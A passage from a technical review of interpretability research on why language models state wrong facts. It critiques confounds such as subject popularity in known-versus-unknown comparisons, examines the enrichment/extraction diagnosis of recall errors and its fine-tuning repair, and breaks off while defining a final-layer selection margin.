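Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever a model is about to guess, and the model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The neuron's activity predicts the error. If suppressing the neuron changes the answer to "I don't know", the neuron also influences the error. But the model still hasn't recalled "Canberra". An earlier component may have failed to supply it, and the neuron may only affect whether the model guesses when a fact is missing.

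A researcher could test whether the neuron caused the recall error by restoring its activation from a successful run, and doing the same for neurons with similar contribution scores as a matched control. The H-neuron studies instead report averages over many questions, which don't show what happened to individual errors. A net loss of 12 right answers could mean that suppression made 12 right answers wrong and corrected none, or that it made 52 wrong and corrected 40. In the second case, researchers could test whether the 40 corrections were genuine repairs.

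## Comparing facts a model knows with facts it does not

Many diagnoses of factual errors start by comparing facts a model knows with facts it does not. Researchers ask the model many questions, label each fact as known or unknown according to whether the answer was right, and record the model's activations. They then look for components that behave differently on the two groups and blame those components for the errors. H-neurons, for example, were identified by comparing questions that a model always answered correctly with questions it always answered wrongly.

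But known and unknown facts differ in many other ways. A model is more likely to know who directed a famous film than who directed an obscure one. A neuron that responds to famous titles will therefore be more active on known facts, even if it plays no part in recalling directors.

### What else differs between the groups

Statisticians call such a difference a confound. The subject's popularity is probably the most important one, though its effect varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared little-known subjects with well-known ones. GPT-5.4's recall (the share of relevant facts it gave) was higher for well-known subjects, at 0.47 compared with 0.34, but its precision (the share of its statements that were right) was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.69. DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher on both measures for well-known subjects, and Llama 4 Scout's scores differed little.

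Names are another confound, because a tokenizer may split an unusual name into more pieces. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous Polish athletes with invented ones whose names were about as long. The number of tokens in the name still distinguished the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.68 under one tokenizer and 0.61 under another.

The wording of the prompt can also differ. Brzezinka asked "Who is" about people and "What is" about cities, and some classifiers trained on cities did poorly on people, with an AUROC as low as 0.64. When the questions about writers and cities had the same wording, classifiers trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. The mix of relations can differ too. A model can often guess a person's citizenship from the name but not the date of birth, so the unknown group may contain more questions about birth dates. A head that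 responds to the word "born" would then look like a cause of errors.

Right and wrong answers differ in popularity. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked ChatGPT for the birthplaces of basketball players and measured each city's popularity by its number of linked Wikipedia pages in different languages. The true birthplace had a median of 132 pages when ChatGPT was right and 75 when it was wrong. The cities it wrongly named had a median of 186. A component that promotes famous cities could therefore contribute to both right and wrong answers. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models were right 45% of the time when they chose an unpopular option and 3% when they chose a popular one, though their confidence was about the same in both cases.

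Finally, the labels come from the model's own answers, which measure its knowledge imperfectly because a model can guess correctly or fail to use a fact it has. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two scientists except for one detail, which fitted only one of them. The models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered a separate question about that detail.

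### A gap with no link to knowledge

Suppose a component is active on 80% of popular subjects and 20% of rare ones, whether or not the model knows the fact. A researcher collects 1,000 known facts, 90% of them about popular subjects, and 1,000 unknown facts, 10% of them about popular subjects. The component would be active on about 74% of the known facts and 26% of the unknown ones, a misleading difference caused entirely by the subjects' popularity.

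| Facts (invented numbers) | Active on popular subjects | Active on rare subjects | Active overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 720 of 900 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |
| Unknown | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

The component is active on 74% of known facts and 26% of unknown ones. But there is no such difference among popular subjects or among rare subjects, so the component can't explain why the model knows one fact about a popular subject and not another.

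Collecting more data wouldn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 facts in each group, the standard error of the gap is only about two points, so the result would be statistically significant. Comparing the component with random neurons wouldn't reveal it either, because most random neurons presumably track popularity less closely and so would predict errors less well.

A repair based on this diagnosis would activate the component when the model is asked about facts it does not know. This might make the model process an obscure subject as if it were a famous one, but there is no reason to expect the model to produce the missing fact.

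### Features that mark known and unknown names

In the best-known study of this kind, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models about several attributes of each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong because of correct guesses or failures to recall.

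Next, they examined features from sparse autoencoders, the same type of feature that Chen and colleagues used to erase facts. For each feature, they recorded how often it was active at the last token of a name and computed

separation = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

For features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. The invented component above would score 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

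"Do I Know This Entity?" looked for features that separated known from unknown entities across four types (players, films, cities and songs). It took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature with the highest minimum. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Testing across types rules out confounds that affect only one type, but not popularity, which affects all four.

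### Refusals, inventions and attention

Ferrando and colleagues then added these features' directions to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about names it doesn't recognize. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for every type of entity. Removing that direction from all the matrices that write to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

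A control experiment added ten random features at the same layer and strength, and it shows that the effect depends on the direction. But the strength was about twice the length of the whole residual stream vector, so the model was probably far from its normal states. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals.

The features also affected answer extraction. Heads that move attributes to the last position normally attend more to known entities than unknown ones. Adding the "known" direction increased their attention to the entity's name, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced it. The increase was significantly larger than with random features in all 10 comparisons for each Gemma model and 7 of 10 for Llama. The reduction was significantly larger in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but only 1 of 10 for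 Gemma 2 9B.

Two further controls addressed what the features respond to:

- On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active 53% to 76% of the time and the "known" features 6% to 22%. This is what we would expect if the features track knowledge, but new songs are also unpopular in the training data, so features that track popularity would behave in the same way.
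- In ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was. But each feature was active on less than 3% of tokens, so a correlation over all text could miss a relationship that holds among names.

Neither control compares known and unknown entities of equal popularity.

The experiments show that the directions can influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals and attention, not whether changing the directions corrects a wrong answer. When they asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. The model declined to answer when steered at strengths from 200 to 400, and described Barnhorst as a soccer player at 500.

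### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced similar circuits in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that one circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, and that "known answer" features can override it. When those features activate by mistake, the model makes up an answer. This could happen when the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person.

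This diagnosis addresses why the model answered instead of declining, not why it failed to recall the fact. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital, its known-answer features probably should be active, because the model has almost certainly learned a lot about Australia.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that boosting features specific to Michael Jordan on the invented name "Michael Batkin" raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. The post presents this as evidence that entity-recognition features are sufficient to cause hallucination. But features specific to Jordan may themselves encode the attribute "basketball", in which case boosting them is closer to inserting the answer than to testing recognition.

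Popularity remains a confound in newer work. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) used a familiarity direction to change how often Gemma-4-12B refused questions about athletes, but acknowledges that the direction may encode popularity, the form of the name, or whether the person is real. The study's classifier learned familiarity from the most popular subjects, so its score is tied to popularity.

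### Errors tied to the subject

Grouping all wrong answers together can hide differences between them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data. If it has learned nothing about a person, it may name a plausible city.

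Researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

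The mix of correct answers and errors depended heavily on the subject's popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. Comparing known facts with unknown ones therefore largely means comparing popular subjects with obscure ones.

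Cheang and colleagues also tested how well different signals could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Classifier using the subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
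| Classifier using the last position's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |

For unassociated errors, page views alone did almost as well as classifiers with access to the model's activations. The classifiers may still have detected more than popularity, because popularity and knowledge usually go together. Testing them on subjects with similar page views would help separate the two.

Associated errors happen to provide nearly such a test. They mostly concern popular subjects, as correct answers do, so page views can't distinguish the two groups. In this comparison, the classifiers' scores fell to between 0.58 and 0.69. But we can't attribute the whole drop to popularity, because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their strong dependence on the subject. Their cutoff was the average for correct answers, so many correct answers probably depended on the subject less than any associated error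 did.

"Sydney" would probably count as an associated error, because the city and the country often appear together. If so, most of the differences researchers find between known and unknown facts have little to do with this error.

Refusal training had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. But it declined only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

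### Famous athletes and false biographies

Brzezinka's study shows that a model can recognize a subject and still get the facts wrong. It covered four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains, Brzezinka chose 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names and asked the models to describe each in one sentence.

One measure of familiarity was how concentrated the activity in an MLP block was. If a_j is the activation of neuron j, its share of the activity is p_j = a_j² / Σ a_i², and the concentration is

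IPR = Σ p_j²

This measure equals 1 if one neuron has all the activity, and 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. The better of this measure and a related one based on entropy distinguished famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, without training on labelled examples. A trained classifier did slightly better.

Familiarity was easy to detect even in the smallest model, which hardly ever described the famous athletes accurately.

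| Model | Classifier AUROC, famous v. invented athletes | Famous athletes described correctly (strict grading) | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

An athlete counted as correct only if all five sampled answers passed. The strict grader failed some answers because the length limit had cut them off, so its counts of correct athletes are probably too low. Small models often identified the athlete but then added false achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

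Brzezinka also tried to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In the eight comparisons with enough examples of both outcomes, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. In three of them, it scored no better than a classifier trained on shuffled labels. The highest score came from the 11B model, which described only nine athletes incorrectly. These results provide little evidence of a signal of factual reliability, though they don't rule one out.

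The unsupervised measures distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well (AUROC 0.97 to 1.00), so the familiarity signal is not just a reaction to odd names. They also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82), which means some other property of the names contributes. Labeling athletes by fame rather than by the model's answers kept lucky guesses from distorting the labels, but made it impossible to separate popularity from familiarity.

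The Bielik models also made little visible use of this information. In 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds about obscure or invented people, they declined to answer only twice. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

### Matching and stratifying

A researcher can address these confounds by matching each known fact with an unknown one that has the same relation and wording, and whose subject is similarly popular and has a name with the same number of tokens. In the invented example, matching on popularity leaves at most 200 pairs, 100 about popular subjects and 100 about rare ones. In these pairs, the component is active on half of the known facts and half of the unknown ones, so the gap disappears.

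Matching can only control for variables that researchers measure. Page views only roughly indicate how often a subject appeared in the training data, and that frequency may matter less than how often the fact itself appeared, because people may rarely write about some attributes of a popular subject. When Ni and colleagues adjusted for the popularity of the subject and the answer, the number of Wikipedia documents that mentioned both correlated most strongly with accuracy.

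Stratifying keeps more of the data. The researcher divides the facts into groups by popularity, compares known with unknown facts inside each group, and averages the differences. But subjects within a group still vary in popularity. Suppose a component is active on 90% of very popular subjects and 70% of moderately popular ones, and the researcher puts both in one group. If 60% of the known facts and 40% of the unknown ones are about very popular subjects, the component is active on 82% of the known facts and 78% of the unknown ones. The four-point gap again comes entirely from popularity. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer facts in each.

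Both methods can also hide a real cause. Models see more text about popular subjects, and some components may learn to enrich those subjects' vectors more fully. Such a component's weak response to a rare subject could cause the model's error, even though the component responds no differently to equally popular subjects. If a gap disappears after matching, it is no longer evidence against the component, but the component could still be a cause. Restoring its activation and checking whether the model then gives the right answer would be a more direct test.

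Researchers can also compare two facts about the same subject, such as Australia's largest city, which the model knows, and its capital, which it doesn't. This keeps the subject's name and popularity the same, but the relation, the wording and the answer all change.

### Two wordings of one fact

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, compared different wordings of the same fact, which kept the subject, relation and answer fixed. They wrote up to four prompts for each relation and looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one prompt and wrong with another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When they asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued "not clear from the provided biographical information".

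Under the logit lens, the right answer was the top-ranked token at the last position in at least one layer in 78% of successful runs but only 31% of failed ones. In that 31%, another token later overtook it. The late MLP blocks also suppressed the right answer more strongly in failed runs than in successful ones.

This design controls for popularity better than the others because the same subject appears on both sides of every comparison. Jiang and colleagues found only a weak relationship between popularity and these failures. A successful wording also supplies the activations a researcher needs to restore a component in the failed run.

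The wording of the prompts is still uncontrolled. In the Barrow example, the failed prompt is a question and the successful one is an unfinished statement. If questions fail more often, a component that responds to the form of a question will differ between successes and failures even if it does not affect recall. To check, researchers could include facts where the question succeeds and the statement fails. A component that tracks failure should behave alike in all failed runs, while one that tracks the form of the prompt should behave alike on all questions, including those that succeed.

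The labels also have limits. Jiang and colleagues examined some 200 failures by hand, and only about half named a wrong entity. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which may have other causes. A success can still be a guess, especially for relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a country belongs to. And because the method requires at least one success, it can't explain errors on facts that the model gets wrong in every wording.

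## Two blamed stages and a repair trained on the answers

Yu and colleagues proposed that factual errors come from a failure in one of the two stages of recall. In an enrichment failure, the early MLP blocks never add "Canberra" to the vector for "Australia". In an extraction failure, they add it, but the later attention heads don't pick it out.

They sorted about 80,000 errors from three models into the two types, then designed a training method to repair both stages. It usually beat ordinary fine-tuning. But the method trains the model on the right answers, so its success is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

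### Sorting errors by the rank of the right answer

The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of incomplete factual sentences such as "The capital city of France is". Yu and colleagues took the model's most probable capitalized token as its answer and counted it as wrong if the right answer didn't begin with that token.

For each error, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP block at the last token of the subject, which ranked the whole vocabulary at each layer. They called the error an extraction failure if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and an enrichment failure otherwise. The cut-off was rank 320 in Llama-2 and rank 502 in the other two models, which have larger vocabularies.

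| | Llama-2 (7B) | Pythia (6.9B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Number of errors | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The cut-off has some basis in the data. When the models answered correctly, the correct answer nearly always reached the top 1% in at least one layer, but for many of the errors it never did.

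Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures because it lacks general knowledge. Pythia's results make this doubtful. Pythia is about the same size as GPT-J, was trained on the same dataset, and answered slightly fewer prompts correctly, yet its share of enrichment failures is less than half as large. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs. The researchers also filtered the prompts separately for each model, so the three sets of errors differ.

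### What the 1% rule can miss

The share of errors attributed to each stage depends on the threshold. An answer whose best rank in Llama-2 is 400 counts as an enrichment failure at 1% and as an extraction failure at 2%. With the same best rank in GPT-J, it would be an extraction failure even at 1%. The paper gives no shares for other thresholds.

Taking the best rank across many layers also makes the test easy to pass by chance. If the right answer's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, the chance of it reaching the top 1% at least once would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. This estimate is rough because real ranks are not independent, but some of the extraction failures could be errors where the MLP blocks supplied nothing useful.

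The rule can also fail in the other direction, because an answer can be available to the heads without ranking high under the logit lens. In the GPT-2 experiments by Geva and colleagues, the answers that heads extracted had an average rank of about 1,000, outside the top 1%. However, those experiments decoded the whole residual stream rather than single MLP outputs, and a few very poor ranks could have raised the average.

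The rule is also less reliable for answers that span several tokens, because it uses only the first one. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the rule measures the rank of "Can", which may be high or low for reasons unrelated to Australia.

Two of the paper's examples are questionable. The example of an extraction failure is a prompt about where Vladimir Nabokov was born. Llama-2 answered "Russia" and the dataset gives "Germany", but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. The example of an enrichment failure is "Mountain City Four was formed in", which the model completed with "December". A month is a natural completion, and if the model took the prompt to ask for a date, as it may have, the error is little evidence of how much it knew about the subject. Nobody has reported how common such cases are among the 80,000 errors.

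The rule does not use attention outputs. It classifies an error as an extraction failure by elimination, when the MLP outputs pass the test but the answer is still wrong. Yu and colleagues later measured the attention outputs, which favoured the right answer over other attributes less strongly in both types of error than in correct answers. This finding partly restates that the answers were wrong, since attention outputs are among the terms that add up to the final logits.

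### Noise that weakens the wrong answer

To test the diagnosis causally, Yu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to prompts that the model gets wrong. They measured the model's preference for the wrong answer as

y = log [p(wrong answer) / p(right answer)]

which is above zero whenever the wrong answer is ahead. The paper lists three runs.

1. Run the prompt normally, save the activations and record y.
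2. Add random noise to the subject's token vectors, keep only the noise samples that bring y below 1, and save the activations again.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more with one activation replaced by its value from the first run, and record y again.

The largest effects came from lower-layer MLP outputs for enrichment failures and from upper-layer attention outputs for extraction failures.

The second step's cut-off of y < 1 is too lenient. The paper says the noise samples it keeps make the model prefer the right answer, but that requires y to be below 0. At y = 0.9, the wrong answer is still about 2.5 times as probable as the right one. The appendix describes an even looser rule, which keeps any noise that lowers y. Under that rule, y fell from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, which leaves the wrong answer about ten times as probable. The two descriptions conflict, because the average could not be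 2.3 if every kept sample had y below 1.

y can also fall without the model recalling anything. Suppose the noise makes "Australia" unrecognizable. "Sydney" loses most of its support, the gap between the two cities shrinks, and y falls, although no component has supplied "Canberra". Selecting noise samples by their effect on y favours disturbances that weaken the wrong answer, so the noisy run is a poor substitute for a run in which recall works.

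The direction of the patching is also unclear. The third step puts an activation from the failed run into the noisy run, which tests whether that activation can bring the error back. The surrounding text describes the opposite procedure, the only one of the two that resembles a repair, in which an activation from a "truthful" run overwrites one in the failed run. The printed formula subtracts the first run's y from the third run's, which matches the text but not the steps. An earlier version of the study, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), subtracts the second run's y, which matches the steps. The researchers probably did what the steps describe, and if so, they never tested whether restoring a blamed component improves the answer. Even if they followed the text instead, the largest average effects were around 1.5, far too small to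 close a gap of 11.7.

### Evidence that there are two kinds of error

The contrast between the two groups is better evidence than the causal check, because Yu and colleagues sorted the errors with the logit lens and then found different patterns in the two groups using a separate, noise-based measurement.

In the earlier version, Yu and colleagues worked the other way round. They first sorted 6,097 Llama-2 errors by whether early or late layers had the larger causal effect, which gave 31.9% early and 68.1% late. They then applied the logit lens and found that lower MLP blocks wrote about as much of the right answer into the residual stream for late errors as for correct answers, and much less for early errors. The shares of early and late errors differ from the 22.1% and 77.9% reported later, but the two measurements seem to be related.

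They also followed a smaller Pythia model through its training. Its lower MLP blocks had nearly finished learning to write the right answers before its upper attention heads began to favour those answers. This fits a pipeline in which the second stage depends on the first.

The two types also differ outwardly. The published version measured how closely the subject's input vector matched those of the two answers. In extraction failures, the match was 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one, compared with 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment failures. Adding noise also made the model prefer the right answer to the wrong one in 55% of samples for extraction failures, compared with 14% for enrichment failures. The researchers think this is because in an extraction failure the model has already retrieved the right answer and is close to selecting it. Alternatively, these wrong answers may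 depend heavily on the subject, so damaging it weakens them more.

The text states that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the table shows lower entropy, which means more certainty, for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76). The figures in the earlier version do match the claim (4.39 for early errors and 4.17 for late ones), so the sentence may be left over from that version. The differences are small in both versions.

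*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes one way extraction could go wrong. Some attention heads read the subject and extract its attributes whether or not they answer the prompt. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. If such a head promoted "Sydney" strongly enough on a prompt about Australia's capital, that would be the kind of extraction failure Yu and colleagues propose.

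### A loss function that contains the answer

The repair is a form of fine-tuning with two extra terms. For a question with a known right answer and the wrong answer that the model gave, training minimizes

L = L_FT + λ × [ − Σ log p_m(right) − Σ log ( p_a(right) / p_a(wrong) ) ]

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the question and its right answer. The probabilities p_m and p_a come from decoding an MLP output and an attention output directly with the model's output layer, and the sums run over a chosen set of layers. The constant λ sets the weight of the extra terms, and Yu and colleagues set it to 1.

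The first extra term rewards MLP outputs that give the right answer a higher probability. If an MLP output gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01, the term adds 4.6 to the loss. This falls to 2.3 if training raises the probability to 0.10. The second term rewards attention outputs that favour the right answer over the wrong one. It adds 1.4 when "Canberra" has a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" has 0.08, and it adds nothing when the two are equal.

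This repair inserts the answer through training. Like the second step of ROME, it starts from the desired answer and allows any change that produces it, even in a layer that did not contribute to the original error.

The choice of layers also fits the diagnosis poorly. Yu and colleagues had blamed MLP blocks in the lower layers for enrichment failures, but they applied both loss terms to layers 20 to 25, well into the upper half of Llama-2's 32 layers. They had found that models write most of the information about the right answer there. Training could still improve the early MLP blocks, because the later outputs depend on them and the paper mentions no restriction on which weights may change. But the loss doesn't require this, and training could lower it by changing only the later layers.

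The repair also doesn't use the diagnosis of individual errors, since Yu and colleagues applied both terms to every question. They had sorted errors on ParaRel prompts but tested the repair on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, and they didn't report how many errors on those two datasets were of each type.

### Better than ordinary fine-tuning

For each model and dataset, the researchers trained on the questions the model had answered wrongly. They measured effectiveness on GPT-4's paraphrases of those questions, and specificity as the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. The table gives effectiveness first and specificity second.

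| Model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 41.8% / 82.3% | 47.6% / 95.5% |
| Pythia, Natural Questions | 37.9% / 89.9% | 46.9% / 92.4% |
| GPT-J, Natural Questions | 34.4% / 86.0% | 43.8% / 89.4% |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 44.1% / 96.5% | 48.2% / 95.6% |
| Pythia, TruthfulQA | 34.7% / 96.7% | 45.9% / 93.5% |
| GPT-J, TruthfulQA | 46.0% / 92.3% | 49.7% / 95.8% |

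Effectiveness rose by 4 to 11 points in all six comparisons. Specificity improved most for Llama-2 on Natural Questions, where the share of right answers that training made wrong fell from 17.7% to 4.5%. The method corrects known errors better than the fine-tuning that the researchers compared it with.

Not all of the 47.6% is due to the repair. When Yu and colleagues left Llama-2's weights unchanged and put five solved examples in the prompt, the model answered 27.5% of the paraphrases correctly, although it had failed on the original questions. They report no figure for the unedited model without examples, so we can't tell how many errors disappeared just because the wording changed.

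The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how the training is set up. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on 1,000 new answers. Accuracy on paraphrases was 67.2% when the model was trained on each answer until it had learned it before moving to the next, and 91.8% when it went through the whole set repeatedly. This 24.6-point difference came from the procedure alone and is several times the gain from the extra terms in Llama-2, though Yu and colleagues used different models and questions.

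The extra terms also provide information that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, because they specify the wrong answer and penalize it. A fairer comparison would add a penalty for the wrong answer at the model's final output, without targeting any internal layer. If this worked equally well, the gain would not come from targeting the two stages.

### The two stages in later work

Other researchers have often repeated the diagnosis. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both failures among the causes of hallucination, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites them as findings about how models work, but neither paper adds new evidence for them.

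*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction using only the models' answers, separating facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but can't recall. Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could think before answering, this fell to 11% or 12%. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and their share of errors was higher in larger Gemma 3 models.

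This supports the idea that many errors concern facts the model has learned. It doesn't confirm the split between enrichment and extraction, because the two studies categorize errors differently. If the weights contain a fact but the early MLP blocks fail to add it on a particular prompt, the error is a recall failure in this study and an enrichment failure for Yu and colleagues.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Using three decoding methods, it found that the right answer can be readable in a model's intermediate states even when the model selects another. But its researchers also withdrew an earlier division of models into types because it had relied on a distorted readout. The 1% rule relies on a single readout, which also needs to be checked for distortion.

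Better enrichment doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024), the subject's vector contained more of the subject's attributes in every instruction-tuned version of LLaMA than in the original model. Yet some of these versions answered reworded questions no more consistently than the original.

The stages may be less distinct than the diagnosis assumes. The earlier version of the study blamed late errors on both attention and upper MLP blocks, while the published version blames only attention. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also found that both attention and MLP blocks take part in extraction.

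Enrichment can also happen through more than one set of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in a Llama and a Qwen model. They passed Merkel's vector through only a few layers, gave the layers in between the activations for Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough, usually longer and deeper than the one the model normally used.

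They studied only correct answers, but the result matters for repairs because training could strengthen a deeper route when an early one fails, leaving the early fault in place. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that edits work by changing a stage that the computation has to pass through, which may not be where the fact is stored.

### Matching repairs to error types

The simplest missing control is to apply the same loss to randomly chosen layers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models at one location at a time, including 160 combinations of layer and module in Llama 3, and the models learned the new answers almost perfectly at nearly every location. Accuracy on paraphrases varied more, with a peak in layers 3 to 8 and a smaller one around layers 20 to 25. A random-layer control would therefore have to test paraphrases, because training almost any layers would probably succeed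 on the trained questions. If layers 20 to 25 did better than random ones, this would show that the choice of layers matters, but not that those layers had failed.

A cross-over experiment would test the diagnosis more directly. Researchers would train one copy of the model with only the MLP term and another with only the attention term, both times leaving out the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which also teaches the answer. They would then measure each copy's fix rate on both types of error. The table shows two possible outcomes.

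| Fix rates (invented numbers) | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: MLP term | 50% | 30% |
| Outcome A: attention term | 25% | 55% |
| Outcome B: MLP term | 50% | 60% |
| Outcome B: attention term | 40% | 50% |

In outcome A, each term works best on the errors it was designed for. The MLP term is 25 points better than the other term on enrichment failures and 25 points worse on extraction failures. In outcome B, the MLP term is 10 points better on both. One type of error is also easier to correct, but matching the repair to the error makes no difference, as we would expect from answer insertion.

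Outcome A could still have another explanation, because the two terms differ in form as well as location. Only the attention term pushes down the wrong answer. Wrong answers in extraction failures tend to have strong links to the subject, so the attention term might correct more of these failures for that reason alone. Using the same formula for both kinds of output would remove this difference. Outcome B could also occur if the 1% rule often puts errors in the wrong group.

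Guo and colleagues came close to a cross-over test when they compared edits to fact-lookup components with other edits, but they changed facts that the models already had right. They also found that unrestricted fine-tuning changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the fact-lookup weights. The repair by Yu and colleagues may do the same, even when the error is an enrichment failure.

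The most informative control would use questions whose answers were not used to train the repair. If extraction failures share a fault in the attention heads, training the repair on half of them should also correct some of the other half. But each enrichment failure may involve a separate missing fact, and training on one fact would not supply another.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) shows that training can improve recall on new questions. In its experiments, a model was trained on biographical statements and on questions about some of them. Mixing the statements and questions, rather than teaching the statements first, raised the model's score on questions outside the training set by over 38 points. A similar test of the repair would have to exclude test questions whose answers also appear in the training half. Otherwise, a model that had only become more likely to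 say "Canberra" could answer new questions correctly without any better recall.

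## Raising the correct answer at the final layer

Yu and colleagues inserted right answers by training a model's weights. A more direct method is to let every layer run as usual and then raise the right answer's score just before the model picks a token. Ruscio and Thompson did this in the revised version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) to study errors that a model makes even when researchers can decode the right answer from its middle layers.

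The edit recovered the first token of the right answer in most failures, but it would have done so whatever had caused the failures. In a more informative second experiment, Ruscio and Thompson moved the model's internal states from a wording of a question that it answered correctly into a wording that it got wrong.

### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson gave each model 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the work on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. The Qwen3 models answered only 11% to 25% of the questions correctly.

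For each failure, they measured the selection margin at the first token of the answer:

selection margin = (logit of the right token) − (logit of its strongest rival)

In the earlier example, where "Canberra" has a logit of 8.2 and "Sydney" has 9.0, the margin is −0.8.

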